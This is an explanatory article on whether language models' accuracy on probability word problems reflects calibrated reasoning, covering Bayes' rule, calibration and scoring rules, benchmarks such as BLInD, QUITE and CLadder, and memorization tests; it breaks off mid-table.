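# Probabilistic reasoning benchmarks for language models: does accuracy on probability problems show calibrated reasoning?

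## What probability problems ask for and what calibration means

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks deal with uncertainty, and many of their questions are word problems like those in a statistics textbook. A typical problem describes a medical test or a draw of coloured balls and gives the relevant numbers, and the answer is a probability. If the text includes every number and assumption needed for the answer, the problem is fully specified, and a grader can check the model's answer against an exact value.

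People who use these models mostly want to know how likely an event is when nobody has supplied the numbers, or how far to trust what the model has just told them. Whether a high score on the word problems is evidence of those abilities depends on exactly what each task requires, so it helps to begin with one problem worked in full.

### Bayes' rule on a medical test

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023), a study of how medical students interpret test results, uses a standard example. In some population, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 90% of the women who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of the women who do not (its false-positive rate). How likely is it that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

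Bayes' rule gives the answer. With *H* for the hypothesis that she has cancer and *E* for the evidence of a positive test, it reads

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Here *P(H)* is the prior, the probability before the test. The likelihoods *P(E | H)* and *P(E | ¬H)* are the chances of a positive result with and without cancer. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after the test. Putting in the numbers,

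$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0981} \approx 0.092$$

or about 9.2%. The same sum is easier in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive; of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive as well. So 9 of the 98 positive results are real.

People find problems of this type hard. Before any training, about a third of the 577 medical students in the study solved one stated in percentages, while 68% solved one stated in counts. The two problems also differed in their stories and numbers, but the result agrees with an earlier meta-analysis of 35 articles.

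The denominator in the calculation is an instance of the law of total probability. For any set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true,

$$P(E) = \sum_i P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.009 and 0.0891, so 9.81% of all women test positive. The law also applies to probabilities that people estimate without calculating. Their estimates for each hypothesis, and for the evidence under each hypothesis, determine what the total probability of the evidence must be. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether the estimates of seven frontier models are consistent with the law when the models judge the parts and the total separately.

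### A calculation, an event and the model's own reliability

A language model given the mammogram problem has to calculate the probability of cancer from the figures provided. A doctor might instead paste in a patient's notes, with no rates in them, and ask whether the patient has cancer. The model then has no formula to apply and has to estimate the probability from what it has learned about such cases. The doctor might also ask how sure the model is that its previous answer was correct, which is a question about the model's own reliability.

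A model's answer to a probability problem and its confidence in that answer need not be close. A model can reasonably answer 9.2% to the mammogram problem and report 99% confidence in that answer, because 9.2% is the probability that the woman has cancer, while 99% is how sure the model is that it calculated that probability correctly.

Papers do not always distinguish between these requests. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ProbabilityBench* about BLInD, an older benchmark whose questions give the probabilities of a network of events and ask for the probability of one of them. In their view, BLInD tests probabilistic reasoning but not the model's own uncertainty about an outcome.

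Success at one kind of task also doesn't imply success at another. A spreadsheet can apply Bayes' rule without error but can't estimate a probability from a patient's notes. A weather forecaster may estimate the chance of rain very well without ever having worked a textbook problem. A model that solves 70 of 100 problems while reporting 99% confidence in all 100 calculates fairly well, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 mistakes.

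*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) measures a case of this last kind with a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and reports its confidence that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability that each guess succeeds. Of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, ten scored between 53.0% and 54.5%; the best possible guesses would score 56.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% and reported 53.4% confidence on average, while Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% and reported 79.8%, a difference in calibration that the scores alone would not reveal.

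### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. When a model states its confidence in an answer, the event is that the answer is correct. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single forecast. It is also distinct from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its reports to tell which answers are wrong.

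The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the answers, or 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. On LifeEval, the ECE was 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3.

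ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and it is easy to game. The model in the example got 72 of 100 answers right, so it could have brought its ECE to zero by reporting 72% every time, though those reports would have carried less information than the ones it gave.

### Scores that reward the true probability

A different approach scores each forecast against what happened. Let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be the reported probability. The Brier score is the average squared error, and log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both:

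$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

(Some papers add up the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles the Brier score of a yes-or-no event.)

Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to see it. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

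$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, which comes from the event's randomness. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Some sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, gives the absolute error |*y* − *q*| as an exercise. If the true probability is 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Plain accuracy is a borderline case, which Gneiting and Raftery class as proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which outcome the forecaster rates most likely, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

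Log loss penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, and it becomes infinite if an event happens that the forecaster gave probability zero. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested Jev, a hosted service that returns probabilities for the options in a request. In 20 of its 990 valid reports on one task, Jev gave probability zero to an outcome that was possible.

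If the true probability is known, there is a more direct measure of error. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the true probability *p* and the report *q* of a yes-or-no event is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only if the two probabilities are equal, and it equals the expected log loss of the report minus the expected log loss of the truth, which is the part of the loss that a better forecaster could have avoided. Computing the divergence requires knowing *p*. A patient either has cancer or does not, and we cannot tell from that single outcome whether the right forecast was 60% or 90%. Dai and colleagues therefore simulate cases whose probabilities they can compute.

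### Two risk groups

These measures can give very different results for the same forecasts, as a small example shows. Half of a population has a 90% risk of some event and the other half has a 10% risk, so the event happens to 50% of people overall. Three forecasters can see who belongs to which half. One says 50% for everyone, one reports the true risks, and one exaggerates them to 99% and 1%. ECE here compares the forecast probability of the event with how often the event occurs.

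| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 90% and 10% (the true risks) | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.144 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, because half of the people given 50% experience the event. But it is useless for deciding whom to treat because it lacks sharpness, the concentration of forecasts away from the middle. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes the same situation with a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, and notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a sharpness part. In the table, the calibration part is zero for the first two forecasters, so the difference between their scores of 0.25 and 0.09 is entirely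 due to sharpness.

The exaggerating forecaster has the opposite fault. Its forecasts have the same accuracy as the true probabilities and only a slightly worse Brier score, but their log loss and KL divergence are clearly worse. A benchmark that grades only the most likely answer would give the second and third rows the same score.

### Getting a probability out of a model

All of these formulas start from a reported probability. There are several ways to get one from a language model, and they can give different values.

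The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a stated probability, which the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Stated probabilities are available for almost any question, and they are what users see.

A second method looks inside the prediction process. At each step a model assigns a next-token probability to every possible next piece of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Multiplying these along an answer made of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

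$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = P(a_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(a_2 \mid \text{prompt}, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. The meaning of the result depends on the question and the answer being scored. The probability of "yes" right after "Does this patient have cancer?" can serve as a forecast of whether the patient has cancer, whereas the probability of the tokens "9.2%" after the mammogram problem is closer to the model's confidence that 9.2% is the correct answer.

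Token confidence also depends on the surrounding words. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower calibration error. This may partly explain why earlier comparisons of the two methods reached opposite conclusions.

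*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method. The model starts to write its confidence as "0.", and the evaluator reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for a range of confidence values, and the evaluator averages the midpoints of those ranges, weighted by the digits' probabilities. A model that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 gets a confidence of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

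The remaining method is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. If 80 runs out of 100 end in "yes", the evaluator records 0.8. This only measures the model's confidence if its answers vary in proportion to that confidence, an assumption that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states explicitly. Two other papers give reasons to doubt it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times for a random coin flip produced heads 85% of the time, and when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it produced 7 in 97% of calls. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 10 of 11 models passed none of its sampling tests when each draw came from an independent call. Imitating a die is a different task from answering a factual question,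 so agreement between repeated answers may still indicate confidence, but these failures mean that evaluators cannot assume a frequency of 85% is equivalent to a stated confidence of 85%.

The same system can give different probabilities for the same event through different interfaces. Chen and Li describe a fully specified problem with an exact answer of 220/317, about 0.694. Jev returned 0.84 through its yes-or-no interface and 0.97 when the event was one of two options. They chose this example afterwards, but across 1,000 problems the average gap between the two interfaces was 0.19.

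### Reasoning mode

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI calls the tokens in these steps "reasoning tokens" and says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Developers can usually choose how much reasoning the model does. Writing out steps helps with the mammogram problem because the model can write down 0.009 and 0.0891 before it divides.

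Reasoning changes what a model's reported confidence refers to. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, about whether the model will be able to solve the question, from confidence afterward, about whether its particular answer is right. Reasoning also makes next-token probabilities harder to interpret as confidence. Once the working ends in a result such as 0.0917, the model will almost certainly repeat it as the final answer, so a high probability for those tokens may show only that the model is copying its own result.

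Reasoning models seem to report better calibrated confidence. On LifeEval, the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. But these are different models with different training, and the chat models were also prompted to work step by step, so the gap is weak evidence that reasoning itself improves calibration.

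A cleaner comparison would switch reasoning on and off within one model, but this is no longer possible for some of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not allow reasoning to be turned off. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the British AI Security Institute's testing software, adds that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also do not return token probabilities at any level of reasoning effort. For those models, evaluators have to rely on stated probabilities and repeated runs.

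### From a correct answer to the other abilities

Developers publish little direct evidence about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. Readers often have only accuracy results. A model that answers 9.2% to the mammogram problem has given the answer that follows from Bayes' rule for that wording and those figures. It might have used a general grasp of uncertainty that would also help it interpret a patient's notes, or a procedure that works only when the text supplies every input. It might also have answered correctly because the problem is one of the most familiar in the subject. What can we infer about a model's other abilities from a correct answer to a word problem?

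## Benchmarks whose answers can be computed exactly

Researchers who need thousands of probability problems usually generate them with a program. The program creates a small artificial world, sets all its probabilities, describes it in sentences and adds a question. It can compute the correct answer from those probabilities, and it can produce new problems when the old ones may have ended up in a model's training data.

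### Making a problem from a Bayesian network

The artificial world is often a Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows. An event's parents are the events whose arrows point to it, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) uses such networks to build BLInD, the benchmark that Dai and colleagues criticize for ignoring the model's own uncertainty.

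The generator first draws the diagram. In BLInD it has two to ten yes-or-no events, all connected, and no event has more than one parent. The events have colours for names, so general knowledge is no help. Suppose the program draws a chain in which green (*G*) points to red (*R*) and red points to white (*W*). It then fills the tables with random numbers, say

$$P(G)=0.3 \qquad P(R \mid G)=0.8,\;\; P(R \mid \neg G)=0.2 \qquad P(W \mid R)=0.9,\;\; P(W \mid \neg R)=0.1$$

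Templates turn every table entry into a sentence, such as "the red event is true with 80% probability if the green event is true". BLInD also includes sentences for the false cases, so a three-event problem has 10 sentences and a ten-event problem has 38.

Each event in a question can be a target, a piece of evidence or absent, which allows 19 patterns for three events. Nafar and colleagues keep only the patterns that require the whole network. "How likely is the green event, given that the white event is true?" is one of these, because the red event lies between the other two in the network.

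To get the answer key, the program passes the tables to a software library for exact inference. With three events we can do the same by hand. In this network the probability of a complete outcome is a product with one factor from each table, *P(G)* × *P(R | G)* × *P(W | R)*, and four outcomes include the white event:

| Green | Red | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
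| true | false | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.006 |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.126 |
| false | false | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.056 |

The total, 0.404, is the probability of the white event, and the first two rows are the cases in which green is true as well. So

$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{0.216 + 0.006}{0.404} \approx 0.5495$$

Learning that the white event happened raises the probability of the green one from 30% to about 55%.

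The last choice is how close an answer must be to the correct one. BLInD accepts any answer within 0.01. Nafar and colleagues found that models were either right or far off, so widening the margin to 0.05 hardly changed the scores. QUITE, a similar benchmark from the same year, allows a relative error of only 0.01%. An answer of 0.55 to the question above would pass under BLInD's rule and fail under QUITE's, so comparing scores across the two is risky.

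### Reading the text and doing the calculation

To solve such a problem, a model has to recover the network from the sentences and then calculate with it. Nafar and colleagues tested the two steps separately, and GPT-4's trouble was clearly in the calculation. It extracted every number and every arrow correctly at every network size. But when it had to write out its reasoning and give an answer, it solved only 29% of the 900 test questions. Its accuracy fell from 78% with two events to 7% with ten.

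The researchers then let models hand over parts of that calculation to a computer, in three ways. One was to write the arithmetic as Python code, which avoids slips in multiplication but still leaves the model to work out the right formula. Another was to write a simulation. For the chain above, the program would make green true in 30% of runs, choose red according to green and white according to red, and repeat. Of 10,000 runs, about 4,040 would have a white event and about 2,220 of those a green one too, which gives 0.55 without any formula. The remaining option was ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, in which the model only has to restate the problem:

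```
0.3::green.
0.8::red :- green.
0.2::red :- \+green.
0.9::white :- red.
0.1::white :- \+red.
evidence(white).
query(green).
```

(The sign `\+` means "not".) The table gives the percentage of the 900 questions that each model solved.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Written reasoning, with examples | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| Arithmetic in Python | 19 | 40 | 48 |
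| Simulation in Python | 46 | 87 | 94 |
| ProbLog | 62 | 89 | 98 |

GPT-4 gained far more from the simulation than from having its arithmetic done for it, so most of its difficulty lay in organizing the inference. The bottom row measures something different from the second. In the bottom row, ProbLog does all the probability theory, so the score of 98% is evidence of little more than GPT-4's ability to translate these sentences into code.

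BLInD's sentences are so regular that a short script could probably translate them too. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) made the translation harder in *QUITE*. They took 14 published networks from fields such as medicine, weather forecasting and car insurance, cut them into 30 smaller ones and wrote 577 questions. The variables have about three possible values on average, and a network takes about 40 statements to describe. A language model rewrote the template sentences in more natural English, and the researchers checked the results. In a sample of 200 numerical statements, 193 were correct, and most of the faulty ones rounded a tiny probability down to zero. At that rate, an average network would have one or two faulty statements, which could be enough for a sound calculation to be marked wrong under such a strict rule.

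GPT-4 Turbo solved about 37% of QUITE's test questions. It solved only 3% when the researchers withheld the statements, so background knowledge explains few of its correct answers. The best system, a much smaller Mistral 7B model trained to translate the text into ProbLog, solved 54.5% but gave no valid answer in over a quarter of its attempts. When it received a correct translation of the statements and had to translate only the question, it solved 87%.

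So that system's main difficulty was reading the text. Nafar and colleagues had concluded that difficulty depends on the number of variables and the depth of the reasoning, not on how natural the language is. In their tests, GPT-4 with ProbLog solved 97 of 100 questions written in more ordinary English. But those texts involved at most four variables, and a few short sentences are easy to translate in any style. QUITE changed the wording, the length and the kind of variable at once, so its results don't show which change caused the difficulty.

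QUITE also separates questions by the direction of the reasoning. In the chain above, we calculate *P(W | G)* by following the arrows from cause to effect, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. *P(G | W)* goes from effect to cause and needs Bayes' rule. The third pattern is called explaining away. If rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely explanation. BLInD cannot test this, because none of its events has two parents. The language models in QUITE did reasonably well only on questions from cause to effect, while the trained translator with ProbLog handled all three kinds.

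A second version of QUITE replaces the numbers with phrases such as "almost no chance". GPT-4 Turbo matched the answer key in 8.7% of cases at best, and its root-mean-square error was 0.34, hardly better than the 0.36 of a system that always answers 50%. The phrases don't fully specify the problems, but the key is still computed from the original numbers, so a reader who takes "almost no chance" to mean 1% when the original number was 2% will get a different answer without making a mistake.

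### Yes-or-no questions

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests causal reasoning with yes-or-no questions. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each example combines a causal graph of binary variables, a question about the graph, a program that computes the answer, and a template for putting the problem into words. Some questions are about interventions or what would have happened otherwise, but others are about ordinary probability, such as whether one event makes another more likely.

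This format leaves most of the calculation untested. In the chain above, both arrows carry a positive influence, so we can tell that the white event makes the green one more likely without computing 0.55. A model that miscalculated the posterior as 0.9 would still answer "yes" and get full marks.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined how much a high score on CLadder means. They generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's original program. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 81% correctly without reasoning mode and 94.7% with it. On questions about the overall probability of an event, reasoning mode raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83% to 99%.

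A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy after training on surface features of the questions: their length, the presence of words such as "increase", and the size of the first few numbers. Many questions have shortcuts. A question about the effect of a treatment may contain up to seven probabilities, but comparing the first two and checking whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer it. For questions of the type "does X affect Y?", the answer is always no, whatever correlation the text gives. Language models can learn these patterns too. Four open models started between 52% and 64%, and after training on 16,000 published examples, all of them exceeded 94% on the new questions.

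In other tests, Clarke and colleagues removed information that a correct solution needs. Without the background and the description of the graph, five frontier models lost 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They think the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

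That is possible, but the evidence is stronger against the benchmark than against the models. The remaining sentences often suggest what the graph must be, so a competent reader could infer it. Where the answer key never depended on the numbers, a model can legitimately answer correctly without them. The gain from reasoning mode is also what we would expect if models were calculating. Clarke and colleagues add that GPT models score about 50% on CounterBench, a separate yes-or-no test of counterfactual reasoning, whereas their random forest scores 79%. It is odd that every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning mode scores at chance, and a fault in the test or the prompt could explain this as well as a lack of transfer could.

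### Questions about whole distributions

Exact answers can also come from standard formulas. *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024) tested models on three tasks using distributions from 12 families, such as the normal and the Poisson. A model had to give a value's percentile, draw random numbers from the distribution, or give the probability that a value falls between two limits. In the first task, for example, the value 110 in a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 is at about the 84th percentile.

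| Model | Average error, percentiles (points) | Average error, probabilities (points) | Mismatch of random draws (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 | 32.7 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.9 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16.5 | 19.4 | 0.76 |

These errors are large. The true percentiles in the test were 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, then 99, so a program that always answered 50 would have been off by about 27 points on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo did only slightly better. On the probability task, always answering 50% would have given an average error of 25 points, which is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and not much worse than the other two models. Percentile errors also varied widely across distribution families. They were 0.5 points for uniform distributions and 2.3 for normal ones, but 28 for the hardest family.

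Paruchuri and colleagues have some evidence for their conclusion that language models can make inferences about distributions. When the prompt included a few solved examples from the same distribution, the models did better than a rule that copies the nearest example, so they must have been interpolating in some way.

The same paper also tests models on 12 real-world distributions that aren't defined by formulas, including the daily steps of Fitbit users, household incomes from the US census and temperatures at weather stations. For example, a model might have to estimate the percentile of a $70,000 income among US households. GPT-4 Turbo was off by an average of 10.7 points on the financial questions and 15.2 on the climate questions. When the researchers supplied the mean and standard deviation and told the model to assume a normal distribution, the errors fell to 5.5 and 4.9. This helped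 even though several of the distributions, including income, are not normal, presumably because it turned a question about the world into a calculation from two given numbers.

### Marking the working as well as the answer

The answer key from a problem generator contains only the final answer. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had human judges grade the working too. They collected 2,000 statistics questions, nearly all adapted from textbooks and open course materials, on topics from basic probability to regression and hypothesis testing. The judges scored the models' solutions to 50 of the questions from 0 to 5, with the final answer weighted 40%, the steps 35%, and interpretation and reasoning 25%.

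The models were small and open. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got the highest overall mark, 4.4. Training on statistics material raised Mistral's mark from 3.2 to 4.3 and Llama's from 3.1 to 3.6. Before that training, Llama scored 2.5 for correctness and 3.6 for explanation, so the judges often found its steps better than its results. Nagarkar and colleagues describe the trained models as comparable to a statistics student, but the marks can't support that comparison because the people in the study only marked answers and no students took the 50 questions.

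The human marks allowed a test of automatic marking. Measures of textual similarity to a reference solution had almost no relation to them. Language models acting as judges did better, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement), but they were lenient with wrong answers. In one problem, a gambler with $50 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until reaching $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 25%. One solution used the wrong states and an unsuitable method, and got about 5%. DeepSeek, which was the best of the three models at solving the problems but the worst at marking them, gave this solution 3.5 out of 5 for correctness and called it "mostly correct".

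### What a correct answer certifies

Strong current models solve fully specified problems of moderate size almost routinely, so the scores for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and their contemporaries are now mainly of historical interest. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), models from early 2026 averaged 0.96 accuracy on 50 textbook exercises. On items that state every probability, *Latent Coherence* finds almost no inconsistency between a model's answers, and models in reasoning mode come close to the exact posterior when they update on given evidence.

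A correct numerical answer to a new problem of this kind is decent evidence that the model turned the text into the right probabilistic structure and calculated correctly with it. If the model used a tool to calculate, it did only the first step itself. A correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of either skill. Both skills are useful, since many scientific and financial documents contain the numbers a reader needs.

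But the generator supplies the relevant events, their dependencies and their probabilities. Every BLInD question needs the whole network, so a model never has to identify irrelevant or missing facts. A doctor reading a patient's notes has to work all of this out before calculating anything. The model also doesn't have to judge whether 0.3 is a sensible probability for the green event. The score doesn't measure calibration either, because a correct answer of 0.55 gets the same credit whether the model was certain or guessing.

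### Answer keys that depend on unstated assumptions

Even a computed answer key can be disputed, because the problem text may leave out something the program assumed. In the chain of green, red and white, the text gives the probability of white when red is true, but it doesn't state that green makes no further difference once we know whether red is true. The product formula relies on that assumption. Without it, *P(G | W)* can be anything from 0.50 to 0.74 given the stated numbers. Most readers who have met such problems will make the assumption without noticing, and then the right answer is 0.55.

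With puzzles in everyday language, readers are less likely to agree on what to supply. The best-known case is the two-children puzzle. A family has two children, and we learn that one of them is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? Suppose that boys and girls are equally likely and births are independent. Then a quarter of families have two boys and half have one of each. The answer depends on how we came to learn about the boy. Let *c* be the chance that we would have learned the same thing from a family with one of each. Bayes' rule gives

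$$P(\text{two boys} \mid \text{what we learned}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + c/2} = \frac{1}{1+2c}$$

The puzzle as stated fits two ways we could have learned about the boy. If we asked the parents whether they have at least one boy, a mixed family would certainly say yes, so *c* is 1 and the answer is 1/3. If we met one of the two children at random, in a mixed family that child would be a boy half the time, so *c* is 1/2 and the answer is 1/2.

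*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), a collection for testing language models, includes the same puzzle in another setting. A greenhouse has 51 petunias and 50 orchids. A thief takes two plants at random and hides them in a bag, but Bob saw that one of the two was a petunia. What is the chance that both are? One plant of each kind is exactly twice as likely as two petunias, so the formula above applies unchanged. The published solution sets *c* to 1/2, as if Bob had glimpsed one of the two plants at random, and gets an answer of 1/2. That is a natural reading, but the text also allows that Bob could tell only that there was at least one petunia in the bag, which makes the answer 1/3. A model that answers 1/3 is marked wrong even if its calculation is correct.

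In another item in the collection, two guards each toss a coin ten times. One reports ten heads and the other reports a mixed sequence. One of them is lying and does not want to be found out, and the question is which guard is more likely to be the liar. Both sequences have probability 1/1024, so "equally likely" is a good answer. But a clever liar would avoid a report as suspicious as ten heads, which suggests that the second guard is lying. Avena and colleagues accept either answer because the choice depends on how the liar thinks.

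Accepting several answers works only if the person writing the key has thought of them all. In a third item, someone has waited an hour for a bus that normally comes every ten minutes, and there may be a strike. The key gives a further wait of about 696 minutes, based on buses starting again at midnight after a strike. A model that puts the first bus at six in the morning will get a longer wait from the same probabilities.

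## Familiar problems and disguised versions of them

The mammogram problem appears in textbooks, lecture notes and psychology papers, often with much the same figures, so it has probably appeared many times in a language model's training data. A model that answers 9.2% may have applied Bayes' rule, or it may have recalled the answer from similar texts. Researchers use the term training-data contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them, in which case the test score partly measures memory. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a question, but they can change the question and see whether the model still solves it.

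### Three ways to change a problem

An evaluator can change a familiar problem's numbers, story or structure. In the mammogram problem, raising the share of women with cancer from 1% to 2% changes the answer to about 17%. A model that has learned the method will still solve the problem, unlike one that remembers only the original answer.

The evaluator might change the story by replacing the women with parcels and the mammogram with a scanner for banned goods. The calculation stays the same, but little in the wording suggests mammograms.

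A remembered method can fail when the structure of the problem changes. Suppose "9% of healthy women test positive" becomes "9% of women who test positive are healthy." The wording is similar, but the answer is now 91%, which is simply 100% minus 9%. The usual steps would give 9.2%, which is wrong.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives rules for a fair test of memorization. The new puzzle should look much like the old one, use the same principle, be about as hard, and have a single answer that differs from the old one. If the answer were the same, a model could get it right by recall. For example, a parcel problem that reuses the mammogram figures still has the answer 9.2%.

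### New numbers

Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, tested more than 30 models on known problems with new numbers. They wrote 230 small programs, each of which produced five variants of one problem. Half of the original problems came from MATH, a widely used collection of 12,500 school competition problems. The other half came from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and the researchers rewrote these as word problems.

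On the MATH half, DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 originals but only 92.5% of the variants, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.7%. DeepSeek-R1 solved all five variants for 98 of the 115 problems, and at most one variant for seven.

Those seven look like the result of memory, but the average fall may have another cause. Competition problem writers choose numbers that work out neatly, and random numbers often don't. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and found no significant rise in calculation errors. However, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell slightly more on the LeetCode half, from 80.0% to 72.2%. The researchers had picked LeetCode because models were unlikely to have met its problems in this form. If memory were the main cause, we would expect a smaller fall there, unless the models also knew the examples that LeetCode publishes with its problems.

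### Simple and hard changes

Changing only the numbers in a problem can't show whether a model is blindly applying a memorized method, because the same method still works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested for this with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each problem, both with a different correct answer from the original. The original method still works on the simple variation but not on the hard one, although the hard change looks almost as small on the page.

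One of the problems is to find the probability that three presenters, chosen at random from ten people at a round table, were sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

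The table gives the percentage of the 279 problems that four of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
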